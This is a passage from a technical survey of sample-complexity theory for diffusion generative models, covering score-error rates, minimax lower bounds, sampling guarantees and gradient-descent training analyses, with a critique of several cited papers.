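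Yakovlev and Puchkin call the rates in the paper incorrect, along with those in two later papers that rely on the same theorem. "Unproved" would be more accurate, because a valid inequality of the same form exists for bounded data. In their version, the factor in front of the mean is 36/σ_δ², where δ is the cut-off time. This factor changes only the constant if δ is fixed, but it can change the rate if δ shrinks like a power of n, as it does in these papers.

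Fu and Lee (2025), in *Approximation and Generalization Abilities of Score-based Neural Network Generative Models*, need much weaker assumptions. They require only that the data have sub-Gaussian tails, with no lower bound on the density and no limit on how fast the score changes. They prove a score error of order

n^(-1) δ^(-d/2),

up to logarithms, for ReLU networks of width about n^(3/d) and depth about log² n.

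We can read this formula as a count of parameters. Noise at time δ blurs details smaller than about √δ, so a region of unit size contains about δ^(-d/2) distinguishable cells. Learning one number per cell gives an error of about the number of cells divided by n. For a density with smoothness β, choosing δ = n^(-2/(d+2β)) turns the formula into n^(-2β/(d+2β)), the same rate as before. Fu and Lee obtain near-minimax rates (close to the best any method can guarantee) for smooth densities by stopping the sampling at a suitable time.

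The result still suffers from the curse of dimensionality, because it covers only cut-off times above roughly n^(-2/d) log n times the square of the sub-Gaussian parameter. With a million examples (n) in 100 dimensions (d), n^(-2/d) is 0.76 before multiplying by the logarithm, so the theorem applies only when the noise is at least as strong as the signal.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

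Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. A common idealisation is that the data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface whose dimension k is much smaller than d. If the surface is flat, the score splits into a pull straight towards the surface, -(z - Πz)/σ_t², where Πz is the nearest point on it, and a part along the surface, which is the score of a k-dimensional problem. The first part is linear in z and easy to compute, so only the second is hard to learn.

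Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, extend this idea to curved surfaces. At high noise levels, they cover the surface with flat patches and write the score as a sum over the patches, with weights that depend on how likely each patch is to contain the clean point. At low noise levels, where flat patches are too crude, they project z onto the surface itself. The pull towards the surface and the movement along it then interact, more strongly where the surface curves sharply. Their network has a subnetwork for each regime and switches gradually between them as t changes.

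If the density on the surface has smoothness β and lies between two positive constants, the score error averaged over noise levels is at most of order

d^(2g+k+2) n^(-2β/(k+2β)),

where the number g depends on β and the curvature. The rate in n is that of a k-dimensional problem. For k = 10 and β = 2, the factor that contains n falls to 0.01 with 10 million examples.

The bound is currently useless for images because it is multiplied by a power of d. If the surface is only gently curved, g is at most β rounded up, so for k = 10 and β = 2 the factor is d^16, or about 10^56 at d = 3,072. With the other constants set to 1, a score error of 0.01 requires about 10^202 examples. This is far fewer than 10^1538, but it does not help explain how networks learn from 50,000 images.

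Curvature also imposes a minimum sample size n. The reach of a surface is the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. A sphere's reach equals its radius, and a surface with a tight bend has a small reach. Zhang and colleagues require n to exceed the reach to the power -(k + 2β). With a reach of 0.1, k = 10 and β = 2, n must exceed 10^14 examples.

Yakovlev and Puchkin relax the geometric assumptions. They model each data point as a uniform draw from the cube [0,1]^k, passed through an unknown map with smoothness β, plus Gaussian noise of fixed size. The surface that the map produces may cross itself or have sharp corners, and data points need not lie exactly on it. The density may vanish in places, which allows well-separated clusters. Real images plausibly have all of these features.

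The proven rate is n^(-2β/(k+2β)) without the added noise and slows to n^(-2β/(k+4β)) with it. For k = 10 and β = 2, reducing the factor that contains n to 0.01 takes 10 million examples without the noise and a billion with it.

The slower rate comes from the constant C_t in the denoising loss. Noisy data are unbounded, so the variance inequality behind localisation cannot be used. Yakovlev and Puchkin instead show that the population risk is at most 1 + a times the empirical risk, plus a term of order p/(an) for a network with p weights. Because the empirical risk includes C_t, the factor 1 + a adds an error proportional to a, even for a perfect network. If the approximation error is ε^(2β), then a must be about that small, and the network needs about ε^(-k) weights. The term p/(an) is then about ε^(-k)/(ε^(2β)n), and setting this equal to ε^(2β) gives ε = n^(-1/(k+4β)), which yields the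 slower rate. An argument that cancelled C_t for noisy data might restore the faster rate.

These bounds are polynomial in d, but the power is large. For k = 10 and β = 2 without added noise, the dependence is d^31, which is 10^31 even when d is only 10. The results show that the exponent of n need not worsen as d grows, but they don't give usable sample sizes.

### Simple log-densities

A distribution can also be easy to learn while filling the whole space. The path-norm condition in *Score-based generative models break the curse of dimensionality* concerns the function f in a density of the form exp(-‖x‖²/2 + f(x)), up to normalisation. If f is zero, the data are standard Gaussian and the score is -z at every noise level. For other f, the denoiser is a reweighted average,

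m_t(z) = E[y exp(f(y))] / E[exp(f(y))], with y = λ_t z + σ_t u,

where u is a standard Gaussian vector. A network can compute f at a number of points y, apply the exponential function and take the ratio of the two averages. The simplicity of f therefore carries over to the score.

For f in the Barron space, the paper bounds the number of examples needed for a total variation distance of ε between the generated and true distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. The formal statement requires slightly more than ε^(-16) examples, but the text after it gives ε^(-10). For ε = 0.1, these are 10^16 and 10^10, ignoring other factors. Neither exponent depends on d.

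The factors exponential in d can be very large. One of them is a number slightly above 1, raised to the power 12d. If that number is 1.025, the factor is about 7 trillion at d = 100. For a mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, the bound also contains e^(d/2), which is 5 × 10^21 at d = 100. The title is therefore accurate for the rate in ε but not for the total number of examples. The paper leaves open whether these factors can be polynomial in d and whether its rate is the best possible.

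### Rates that no method can beat

The exponential sample sizes for smooth densities are inherent to the estimation problem. A minimax lower bound shows that every method, with or without a neural network, has at least a certain error on the hardest density in a class.

The standard argument divides a k-dimensional cube into cells of width w. In each cell, we raise the density slightly on one half and lower it on the other, choosing the direction by a coin toss. Smoothness β limits the size of these changes to about w^β. A cell receives about nw^k examples, so chance alone makes the shares of its two halves fluctuate by about 1/√(nw^k). If w^β is no larger than this fluctuation, no method can reliably recover the coin tosses. The two are equal when

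w = n^(-1/(k+2β)).

Every method then gets a fixed share of the cells wrong, and its total variation error is at least of order w^β = n^(-β/(k+2β)).

For k = 10, β = 2 and 10 million examples, w is 0.32, which gives 100,000 cells with 100 examples each. The density changes by about 10 per cent within a cell, and the chance fluctuation is also about 10 per cent.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into another. A wrong guess about a cell misplaces a mass of relative size w^β by a distance of about w, so the lower bound is w^(β+1) = n^(-(β+1)/(k+2β)). Niles-Weed and Berthet proved this bound in 2022 for k of at least 2, and Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound with the same dependence on n for diffusion models on manifolds. Their upper bound also includes a power of d that the lower bound lacks, so it may be possible to reduce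 that power.

These lower bounds on the error of the generated distribution also limit how well any method can learn the score. The squared total variation error of the samples is at most a constant times the score error summed over noise levels, apart from errors due to the starting point, finite steps and the cut-off. If a method's summed score error were much smaller than n^(-2β/(k+2β)) down to a very small cut-off time δ, its samples would be more accurate than the lower bound allows. The exponent in the score rates for smooth densities is therefore the best possible when δ tends to zero fast enough.

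The limit is different at a fixed noise level, because noise smooths the density. Yakovlev and Puchkin show that in their model with added noise, the log-density has derivatives of every order, and they bound the size of these derivatives. They argue that a suitable estimator could then reach a score error of order 1/n, up to logarithms, with a constant that is probably exponential in d. Their own rate of n^(-2β/(k+4β)) therefore cannot be optimal when d is fixed. It might be optimal when d grows at least as fast as log n, but they leave that question open.

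Mei and Wu give no lower bound for Ising models, and a rough calculation suggests that their sample sizes are far larger than necessary. If we fit the 4,950 couplings of a 100-coordinate model directly by maximum likelihood, classical large-sample theory gives an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 4,950/(2n) between the true and fitted distributions. The score error integrated over all noise levels is at most this divergence, which is about 0.0025 per coordinate with 10,000 examples. Maximum likelihood can be very expensive to compute for Ising models, and it requires knowing the form of the distribution. Still, 10,000 examples contain enough information to learn the score to this accuracy, while the ResNet bound requires a trillion for an error of 0.01.

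## Low noise levels and the quality of generated samples

Users of a diffusion model see only the samples it generates, so a bound on the score error is useful for what it implies about those samples. Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization*, write that early theorems linking score error to sample quality needed restrictive assumptions on the data or gave bounds exponential in the problem parameters. Their theorem assumes little more than that the data have a finite second moment. Mei and Wu combine this theorem with their own bound on the score error.

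### From score error to generated data

Suppose the sampler visits the noise levels T = t_0 > t_1 > … > t_N = δ. During the step from t_k to t_(k+1), which has length h_k, it keeps using the score estimate computed at t_k. Let p_δ be the density of the data at noise level δ, and p̂ the density of the sampler's output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p_δ ‖ p̂) = E log(p_δ(z)/p̂(z)), with z drawn from p_δ,

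is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the data coordinates have mean square at most 1 on average and no step is longer than κ min(1, t_(k+1)), then

(1/d) KL(p_δ ‖ p̂) ≤ C (Σ_k h_k · [score error at t_k] + κ²N + κT + e^(-2T)),

where C is a numerical constant. The sum is the weighted score error. The terms κ²N + κT come from moving in finite steps, and e^(-2T) comes from starting at a standard Gaussian instead of p_T. Benton and colleagues assume data with identity covariance, and Mei and Wu extend the proof to a general covariance matrix.

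The first term has a short derivation. Over a short step of length h, the exact reverse process and the sampler both add Gaussian noise of variance 2h to each coordinate. Their drifts differ by 2(s - ŝ), where ŝ is the estimated score, so from the same starting point their means after the step differ by 2h(s - ŝ). Two Gaussians with the same variance v and means a distance a apart have divergence a²/(2v), which here equals h‖s - ŝ‖². These divergences add up over successive steps, and the divergence between the distributions of endpoints is at most the divergence between the distributions of whole paths. Girsanov's theorem is the continuous-time version of this calculation. The average is over paths of the exact process, so errors count only at points that real noised data would reach.

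The finite-step terms depend on how the sampler spaces its noise levels. Mei and Wu use equal steps of length κ from T down to 1, after which each step divides the noise time by 1 + κ. With κ = 0.01, T = 5 and δ = 0.01, this takes N = 863 steps, and κ²N + κT is about 0.14. Reducing that sum to 0.01 takes about 12,000 steps. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) surveys more recent samplers that need far fewer steps for high accuracy. These save computation, but they don't reduce the number of training examples needed, because the score error is a separate term in the bound.

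The argument requires the sampler to add noise, since the formula a²/(2v) is infinite when v = 0. Many practical samplers are deterministic, and Mirafzali and Marinescu cite an example showing that, for these samplers, a small mean squared score error does not guarantee a small total variation error. A velocity error that oscillates rapidly in space can be tiny everywhere and still push the generated points into many narrow clusters. Guarantees for deterministic samplers therefore also require control of the derivatives of the score error.

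A KL divergence that is small per coordinate can still be large in total. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). If KL/d is 0.01 and d is 100, the total divergence is 1 and the bound on the total variation distance is 0.71, which is weak because that distance never exceeds 1.

### The cost of low noise

Mei and Wu's theorem for Ising models bounds the score error by a constant times (λ_t²/σ_t⁴)e, where e is the sum of the variational, ResNet and generalisation errors. The factor λ_t²/σ_t⁴ comes from Tweedie's formula and grows as the noise level falls, from 2 at σ_t² = 0.5 to 90 at σ_t² = 0.1 and about 9,900 at σ_t² = 0.01.

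At low noise, the theorem can be weaker than a guarantee that needs no training. A network that outputs zero has a score error of at most 1/σ_t², which is 100 at σ_t² = 0.01. The theorem's bound of 9,900e improves on this only if e is below about 0.01.

The sampler spends little time at low noise levels, which offsets part of the growth. Since λ_t²/σ_t⁴ decreases with t and each step uses the estimate from its noisier end, the weighted sum is at most an integral that we can compute exactly:

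Σ_k h_k λ_t²/σ_t⁴ ≤ ∫ λ_t²/σ_t⁴ dt = ½(1/σ_δ² - 1/σ_T²) < 1/(4δ).

In the sum, t stands for t_k, and the integral runs from δ to T. Mei and Wu prove a cruder bound of 100(1 + 1/δ), and their sampling theorem keeps only its order, 1/δ. The lowest noise levels dominate, because the interval from δ to 2δ contributes about half of the integral.

| Cut-off time δ | λ_t²/σ_t⁴ at δ | Integral over noise levels | Typical displacement per coordinate | Largest e for a score term of 0.01 |
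|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.0044 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.0004 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 250 | 0.045 | 0.00004 |

The displacement column shows the error introduced by stopping early. The sampler targets p_δ, whose points differ from clean data by a root mean square of about √(2δ) per coordinate. Reducing δ tenfold makes the output about three times as sharp but requires e to be ten times smaller. If the generalisation error is of order 1/√n, this takes a hundred times as many examples. For images with 256 grey levels scaled to [-1,1], a displacement of one grey level corresponds to δ ≈ 0.00003 and an integral of about 8,000.

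This theorem requires δ > 0 for every n. At δ = 0 the bound is infinite, and for Ising data so is the divergence itself, because the data have no density but the sampler's output does. Learning also becomes harder near clean data in many cases. Mirafzali and Marinescu note that the variance of the training target given z, summed over coordinates, grows like d/σ_t² for data with a density and like k/σ_t² for data on a k-dimensional surface.

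The guarantee is weak even at a moderate cut-off. In the table of network sizes for Ising models with d = 100, a generalisation error of 0.001 required 810 trillion examples, with all constants set to 1. With a cut-off of t = 0.05, the integral is 4.75, so this error contributes 0.48 to the total divergence. That gives a total variation bound of 0.49 before we add the other errors.

### Where the exponent 18 comes from

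As an example of their result, Mei and Wu give a sample size of order log³(1/ε)/ε^18 for reaching W²/d ≤ ε², up to a constant, where W is the Wasserstein distance between generated and clean data. If the coordinates are ±1, an error of this size with ε = 0.1 corresponds to flipping about one coordinate in 400.

Beyond the theorem, the calculation assumes that the variational error is at most of order 1/d at every noise level, which Mei and Wu conjecture for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. It also assumes that the learned distribution satisfies a transport inequality, W² ≤ C·KL, with a constant C that does not depend on d.

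The transport inequality excludes distributions with distant clusters. Suppose one distribution sets all d coordinates to +1 or all to -1 with equal probability, and another uses the same two points but gives the first probability 1/2 + a. Their divergence is about 2a², but turning one into the other means moving probability a over a distance of 2√d. The squared Wasserstein distance is therefore 4a²d, about 2d times the divergence.

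Under these assumptions, the total error per coordinate is of order δ + e/δ plus the finite-step and starting errors. Taking δ = ε² controls the first term and forces e down to ε⁴. The other choices follow:

| Quantity | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise level T | log(1/ε) | e^(-2T) must be at most ε² |
| Sampling steps N | log²(1/ε)/ε² | κT and κ²N must be at most ε² |
| Dimension d | ε^(-4) | The variational error 1/d must be at most ε⁴ |
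| Width M | ε^(-6) | d²/M² must be at most ε⁴ |
| Depth L | log(1/ε) | A^(2L) must be at most ε⁴ |

The network has about MdL weights, which is log(1/ε)/ε^10. The bracket L log(BL) in the generalisation bound adds a factor of log²(1/ε). For the generalisation error to be at most ε⁴,

√(log³(1/ε)/(ε^10 n)) ≤ ε⁴, and therefore n ≥ log³(1/ε)/ε^18.

With ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the data have 10,000 coordinates, each residual block has a million hidden units, and n is 1.2 × 10^19.

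Oddly, higher accuracy requires data of higher dimension, because neither a larger network nor more data reduces the variational error in this theorem. For d = 100 and a variational error of 1/d, the argument cannot guarantee an ε much below 0.32. For dimensions above ε^(-4), keeping d separate from ε gives a sample size n of order d² log³(1/ε)/ε^10.

A generalisation gap of order 1/n would replace the condition above with log³(1/ε)/(ε^10 n) ≤ ε⁴. The required sample size would then fall to ε^(-14), up to logarithms, because localisation removes the squaring of the target ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, n would be 10,000 times smaller, but still about 10^15.

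Changing the cut-off saves more. Ising coordinates are ±1, so we can stop at a moderate noise level and round every coordinate to the nearer value. Rounding changes a coordinate only if its noise is larger than λ_δ/σ_δ standard deviations in the wrong direction. For ε = 0.01, the permitted share of wrong coordinates is 1 in 40,000, which allows δ ≈ 0.03 instead of 0.0001. In general, 1/δ needs to grow only like log(1/ε), and e only has to reach about ε². If the variational error is 1/d and the rounded output satisfies the transport inequality, repeating the calculation with d = ε^(-2) and M = ε^(-3) gives much smaller exponents:

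| Generalisation gap | Cut-off δ = ε² | Moderate cut-off, then rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1/√n | ε^(-18) | ε^(-9) |
| Order 1/n | ε^(-14) | ε^(-7) |

Half of the exponent 18 therefore comes from running the sampler almost to zero noise, which is unnecessary when the data take known discrete values. Rounding to a known grid would help less for photographs, because their 256 grey levels are close together.

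### Rare data and squared error

The growth of the sample size at low noise is not just a weakness of the proofs. Gupta and colleagues give two distributions with scores that no method can reliably tell apart without polynomially many samples in 1/σ. Consider the one-dimensional mixtures

p_1 = (1 - η) N(0, σ²) + η N(-R, σ²) and p_2 = (1 - η) N(0, σ²) + η N(R, σ²),

where N(a, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean a and variance σ², η is small, and R is much larger than σ. These are the noised versions of data that are nearly always 0 and occasionally -R or R. With far fewer than 1/η examples, we probably see only the common component, which is the same in both mixtures.

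Suppose the true distribution is p_1 and we choose the score of p_2. The two scores nearly agree near 0. Near -R, the true score points to the centre at -R and has size about 1/σ. The score of p_2 has size about R/σ² there, because under p_2 such a point is an extreme draw from the component at 0. The squared error is about R²/σ⁴ on a fraction η of the points, so the mean squared error is about ηR²/σ⁴.

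This error matters because the sampling theorem asks for a score error of about ε²/σ_t² at each noise level. Under that requirement, the weighted sum is at most ε²(T + ½ log(1/(2δ))), which is small enough for accurate sampling up to a logarithm. If we set η = ε²σ²/R², the wrong score has an error of ε²/σ², just at the permitted size. Avoiding a larger error therefore takes on the order of

1/η = R²/(ε²σ²)

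examples. With R = 1, σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the rare component has probability one in a million. Among 100,000 examples, it is absent with probability 90 per cent.

For one-dimensional data in [-1,1], we can compare this lower limit with the upper bounds for clipped networks. Requiring (λ_t²/σ_t⁴)√(p/n) to be at most ε²/σ_t² gives n of order p/(ε⁴σ_t⁴) at low noise, where p is the number of weights. The localised bound gives p/(ε²σ_t²), again up to logarithms. Localisation therefore achieves the best possible dependence on the noise level for mean squared error over general bounded data. Improving on it would require stronger assumptions about the data or a different measure of error.

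In the example, a sampler that never produces the rare component has a total variation error of only about one in a million. The divergence KL(p_1 ‖ p̂) is about 0.005, thousands of times larger, because the sampler gives almost no probability to a region that contains some of the data.

In another example from Gupta and colleagues, the data come from a single Gaussian N(0, σ²), but the network class also contains a function that equals the true score up to some distant point and is wrong by S/σ² beyond it. If a new sample crosses that point with probability 1/(10n), all n training points probably fall short of it, in which case the error does not affect the training loss. Yet the mean squared error is about S²/(10nσ⁴), which grows without bound as S increases.

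(The formal lemma places the switch about 10√(log n) standard deviations out, which is too far to give the stated error of order S²/n, but the conclusion still holds because S is arbitrary.) Clipping removes this problem by limiting S, but it doesn't help with the rare component at ±R.

### Quantile error

Gupta and colleagues therefore ignore a small fraction of the noised points. The quantile error of an estimate ŝ at level q is at most a if

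P(‖ŝ(z) - s_t(z)‖ ≥ a) ≤ q.

The quantile error does not depend on the size of the errors on the excluded fraction q. Gupta and colleagues compare it at q = 0.01 with mean squared error in a simulation of the two mixtures with σ = 1, η = 0.001 and R = 10,000. The wrong score has a mean squared error of about 100,000. Even a sample of 1,000 contains no examples from the rare component 37 per cent of the time. The wrong score's quantile error is practically zero, because the two scores differ on only about 0.1 per cent of the points.

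A score estimate that is accurate only with high probability is still good enough for sampling. Suppose that at each of the N noise levels the error exceeds ε/σ_t with probability at most q/N. By a union bound, the error along a path of the exact reverse process is at most ε/σ_t at every level with probability at least 1 - q. The proof uses a hybrid process that follows the true score until the accumulated squared error exceeds a fixed limit, then switches to the estimated score.

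The hybrid rarely switches, so it is close to the exact process. It is also close to the sampler, because the two differ only before the switch, when the accumulated error is within the budget. Girsanov's theorem bounds the divergence between the hybrid and the sampler, and Pinsker's inequality converts it into total variation. Apart from the finite-step and starting errors, the total variation error is at most of order

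q + ε√(T + log(1/δ)).

The argument does not bound the divergence between the exact process and the sampler, because a rare but very large error could make that divergence arbitrarily large.

With this measure, the number of examples for a fixed noise level no longer depends on σ_t. A network that errs by at least ε/σ_t on a fraction q of the points has a mean excess loss of at least ε²q/σ_t². The label noise has squared length of about d/σ_t², so for an excess loss of mean r, the average over n examples fluctuates by about √((d/σ_t²)r/n). Training rejects the network if the mean is larger than the fluctuation. At r = ε²q/σ_t², this requires

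n ≥ d/(ε²q), up to a constant.

The noise level cancels. Very large errors would invalidate the variance estimate, so the proof caps their contribution. The cap is safe because an error much larger than √d/σ_t raises the training loss regardless of the label noise on that example. The union bound over networks then multiplies n by about pL log Θ, where Θ again bounds the size of each weight.

### The theorem and its assumption

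Combining the noise levels, Gupta and colleagues prove that

n of order (d²pL/ε³) log Θ · log³(1/γ)

is enough, up to further logarithms and with an exponent of ε that later work disputes. With 99 per cent probability over the training data, the sampler's output is then within total variation distance ε of a distribution close to the data. "Close" means a Wasserstein distance of at most γ times the root-mean-square length of a data point. For data of unit variance, γ corresponds to a cut-off time of order γ².

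With the omitted factors set to 1, the formula gives 4.3 × 10^15 examples for d = 100, five layers, 1.26 million weights, Θ = 2, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. Reducing γ to 0.0001 multiplies this number by 8. The same reduction would multiply the 2020 bound of Block and colleagues, as Gupta and colleagues apply it, by a million, because that bound grows like γ^(-3).

A generator with a total variation error of ε = 0.01 can leave out a kind of data that makes up less than 1 per cent of the distribution. This error is small for someone who wants typical images but serious for someone who wants rare cases.

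The theorem assumes that the second moment of the data is neither extremely large nor extremely small, and that the network class can represent the score at every noise level the sampler uses. The detailed version requires some network in the class to have a mean squared error, summed over coordinates, of at most a constant times

0.01 ε³/(N²σ_t² log(d/γ)), with N of order d log²(1/γ).

In the same example, N is about 2,100 and the permitted error is 2.4 × 10^(-13)/σ_t². The score's mean squared length can be as large as 100/σ_t², so the best network must match the score to about one part in 20 million. Mei and Wu's iterative construction is far less accurate than this for 100 coordinates. Even a variational error of 1/d² per coordinate would be tens of billions of times too large at the middle noise level.

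The logarithmic dependence on γ also holds only if the size of the network stays fixed. Larger weights at low noise increase the bound only slightly, because it depends on Θ logarithmically, but the number of weights p multiplies the whole bound. For general data, less noise reveals finer detail, and the number of cells used in Fu and Lee's bound grows like δ^(-d/2). If p has to grow at that rate, the number of examples the theorem requires is again polynomial in 1/γ, with an exponent of about d.

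## Networks trained by gradient descent

The bounds so far apply to the empirical risk minimiser Ŵ, the network in the class with the smallest training loss. In practice, training starts from random weights, descends the gradient of the loss and stops after a chosen number of steps. The loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights, and nobody can check whether the final network is close to the minimum.

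### Optimisation error

Let W̃ be the weights that training returns. Their optimisation error is

ω = R̂(W̃) - R̂(Ŵ),

the amount by which the final training loss exceeds the smallest possible one. It adds one term to the basic inequality:

score error of W̃ ≤ approximation error + ω + 2 · max over W of |R̂(W) - R(W)|.

The last term stays the same because uniform convergence covers every network in the class, including the one training finds. The localised bound for a finite class has an extra term of 2ω, so its 1/n rate is useful only if training also reduces ω to about 1/n.

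We cannot measure ω, because R̂(Ŵ) is unknown. The loss identity gives another bound that avoids the minimiser altogether:

score error of W̃ ≤ R̂(W̃) - C_t + max over W of |R̂(W) - R(W)|.

The training loss R̂(W̃) is observable, and Xu and colleagues have shown how to estimate C_t for image datasets. This bound doesn't need a theory of approximation either, but for image networks the maximum on its right-hand side is still far too large for the bound to be useful.

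A positive ω can even help. In the toy training set with two examples, stopping at a = -1 instead of at the minimiser a = -2/3 leaves an optimisation error of 0.06 but lowers the score error from 0.21 to 0.10.

### A condition on the gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss on one or a few examples and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. If every step uses new examples, the average of this gradient is the gradient of the population risk R, so the analysis can use R directly instead of the empirical risk.

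To prove that SGD reaches the minimum, we need to exclude places where the gradient vanishes but the risk is still high. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition does this by requiring, for some μ > 0 and every W in the class,

½‖∇R(W)‖² ≥ μ (R(W) - R(V)),

where V is again the best network in the class. Convex functions with a strictly positive curvature satisfy the condition, and so do some functions that are not convex.

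Suppose also that the gradient changes at most H times as fast as the weights. A step of size 1/H along the exact negative gradient then lowers the risk by at least ‖∇R‖²/(2H). By the PL condition, this is at least a fraction μ/H of the excess risk, so the excess shrinks geometrically. If the gradients are random with variance ν² and the size of step j decreases like 1/j, the excess after n examples is of order Hν²/(μ²n).

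The straight lines f(z) = az satisfy the condition. At the middle noise level, their population risk is 1 + (a + 1)², which gives μ = 2. One pass through n new examples, with step size 1/(2j) at step j, leaves an expected excess risk of about 1/(2n), or 0.00005 for n = 10,000. The exact empirical risk minimiser has no lower expected excess risk to leading order.

The ResNets violate this condition. One example is a ResNet whose residual-block matrices are all zero and whose input and output maps give the best straight line, f(z) = -z. A small change to W1 alone has no effect because the hidden units output zero, and a small change to W2 alone has no effect because W1 multiplies the result by zero. No small change to the input or output map reduces the error, since the line is already the best one. The gradient is therefore zero, but the score error is 0.10, while the ramp network in the same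 class achieves 0.014. The condition would require 0 ≥ 0.086μ, which is false for every positive μ. A fully connected network also violates the condition when all its weights are zero.

Random gradients usually push SGD away from such a point, and the condition may well hold in a region around a good minimum. In *Improved Sample Complexity For Diffusion Model Training Without Empirical Risk Minimizer Access*, Gaur, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) assume the condition for the whole class. They call it restrictive but cite work showing that it holds for networks with many more weights than examples. That evidence is of limited use here because it concerns the loss on a finite training set, which such networks can reduce to zero by fitting the noise in every label. The population risk is an average over infinitely many examples, which always outnumber a network's weights.

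### Counting samples without the exact minimiser

Under the PL condition, Gaur and colleagues give a sample size of order ε^(-4) for a total variation error of ε plus a fixed approximation error. They compare this with the theorem of Gupta and colleagues, after correcting its stated exponent from 3 to 5.

The correction concerns N, the number of noise levels. Gupta and colleagues allow the score estimate to be inaccurate with probability at most ε/N at each level, which requires the number of examples, n, to be about dN/ε³. Their formula for N contains the factor d/(ε² + η²), where η is the failure probability. If η is fixed, N stops growing once ε is well below η, so n grows like 1/ε³. But the finite steps cause an error of about √(d/N), so the total error then never falls below about η. Reaching an error of ε requires N of order d/ε², so n grows like d²/ε⁵.

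The recount is therefore right for this sampler. In the earlier example with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, it raises the requirement from 4.3 × 10^15 to 4.3 × 10^17 examples. A sampler that needs fewer steps would lower this requirement if the same proof applied to it.

Any bound of order 1/√n on the score error gives the exponent 4, so the exponent has little to do with how the network is trained. Mei and Wu's bound is one example, when the network and the cut-off time are fixed. The localised bound has exponent 2.

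The bound of Gaur and colleagues grows much faster with network size than earlier bounds, because it contains the width raised to the power 2L, where L is the number of layers. Gaur and colleagues say in the abstract and conclusion that the bound does not depend exponentially on the network parameters, but acknowledge in the introduction that it does. With the other factors set to 1, the formula gives about 10^34 examples for five layers of width 400, d = 100 and ε = 0.1. It improves on the corrected bound of Gupta and colleagues only when ε is below about 4 × 10^(-18).

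The proof also has a gap. It bounds the statistical error by applying a uniform bound to a class of only two functions, the best network V and the empirical risk minimiser. Such a bound does not apply to this class because the minimiser depends on the data.

Their assumptions allow a simpler and stronger argument. One of their lemmas compares the SGD output directly with V and bounds its excess population risk by order 1/n. This lemma alone, without the empirical risk minimiser, gives n of order ε^(-2)Hν²/μ². The final bound also contains a smaller mistake. It adds the approximation error itself when it should add a multiple of its square root, so an approximation error of 0.01 contributes about 0.1 to the total variation error.

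### New examples at every step

*Finite-Time Online Sample Complexity for Conditional Diffusion Models* (Gaur, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models that generate data to match side information, such as a caption. Each training step draws new data pairs, noise levels and Gaussian noise, so the number of online samples n is also the number of data points. The theorem does not cover training that reuses the same images with fresh noise.

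The analysis keeps the complexity G of the network class separate from n. Apart from the starting error and the finite steps, the total variation error is at most of order

√(T · [approximation error + excess risk after n samples]).

The approximation error depends only on G. The excess risk consists of a term that depends on the starting weights and shrinks quickly, plus a term of order Hν²/(μ²n). If H, μ and ν stay bounded as the class grows, an error of ε requires, up to logarithms,

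n of order ε^(-2) and G of order ε^(-(2 + k_x/β_x + k_y/β_y)).

Here k_x and k_y are the intrinsic dimensions of the data and the side information, and β_x and β_y are the corresponding smoothness exponents. With k_x = 10, k_y = 4, β_x = β_y = 2, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the formulas give a network complexity of a billion and only 100 training examples.

Gaur and colleagues extend the result to the original data distribution, again with n of order ε^(-2). This rate relies heavily on the assumption that the constants are bounded. For densities with smoothness 2 in ten dimensions, the minimax lower bound is about 10^7 examples at ε = 0.1, whatever the method, so the constants cannot stay bounded for all such densities. The paper states this assumption explicitly and also gives the bound in terms of H, μ and ν. It assumes the PL condition only in a region that SGD never leaves, but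 does not prove that a neural network has such a region. The step sizes also depend on μ, which a practitioner would not know.

Without the PL condition, general theory guarantees much less. Strasman, Surendran and Le Corff (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Score-based Generative Models*, prove that after n steps the squared gradient, averaged over the run, is at most of order log n/√n. A run that stayed at the ResNet with zero blocks, where the gradient is zero, would satisfy this bound. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

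### Very wide networks

If a network has enough hidden units, training changes each weight only slightly, and the output is almost a linear function of the change in the weights. Gradient descent then acts like regression with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. Its value for two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients, with respect to the weights, at those inputs. We can therefore track the error itself for very wide networks.

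The kernel splits the error into independent patterns, each with its own eigenvalue q. Each gradient step of size α multiplies the error in a pattern by 1 - αq. With α = 0.5 and 500 steps, a pattern with q = 0.01 is 92 per cent learned, and one with q = 0.0001 is only 2.5 per cent learned. Smooth patterns usually have the larger eigenvalues, while label noise is spread over all the patterns. If training stops early, the network can therefore learn much of a smooth score without fitting much of the noise.

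*Neural Network-Based Score Estimation in Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) applies this approach to a two-layer network trained by gradient descent with early stopping. Its guarantee covers both optimisation and generalisation, and it appeared before Gaur and colleagues claimed to be the first to do without the exact minimiser. Strasman and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires bounded data, projection of the denoiser's output onto a fixed ball (as in Mei and Wu), and the full gradient at every step.

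Strasman and colleagues replace the full gradient with SGD on new examples and allow sub-Gaussian data. They train only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network. They do not clip the network's output but assume it grows at most polynomially with the input throughout training. Their bound on the root of the weighted score error has four parts: the error that training has not yet removed, the effect of finite width, the randomness of SGD, and the contribution of noised points outside a large ball.

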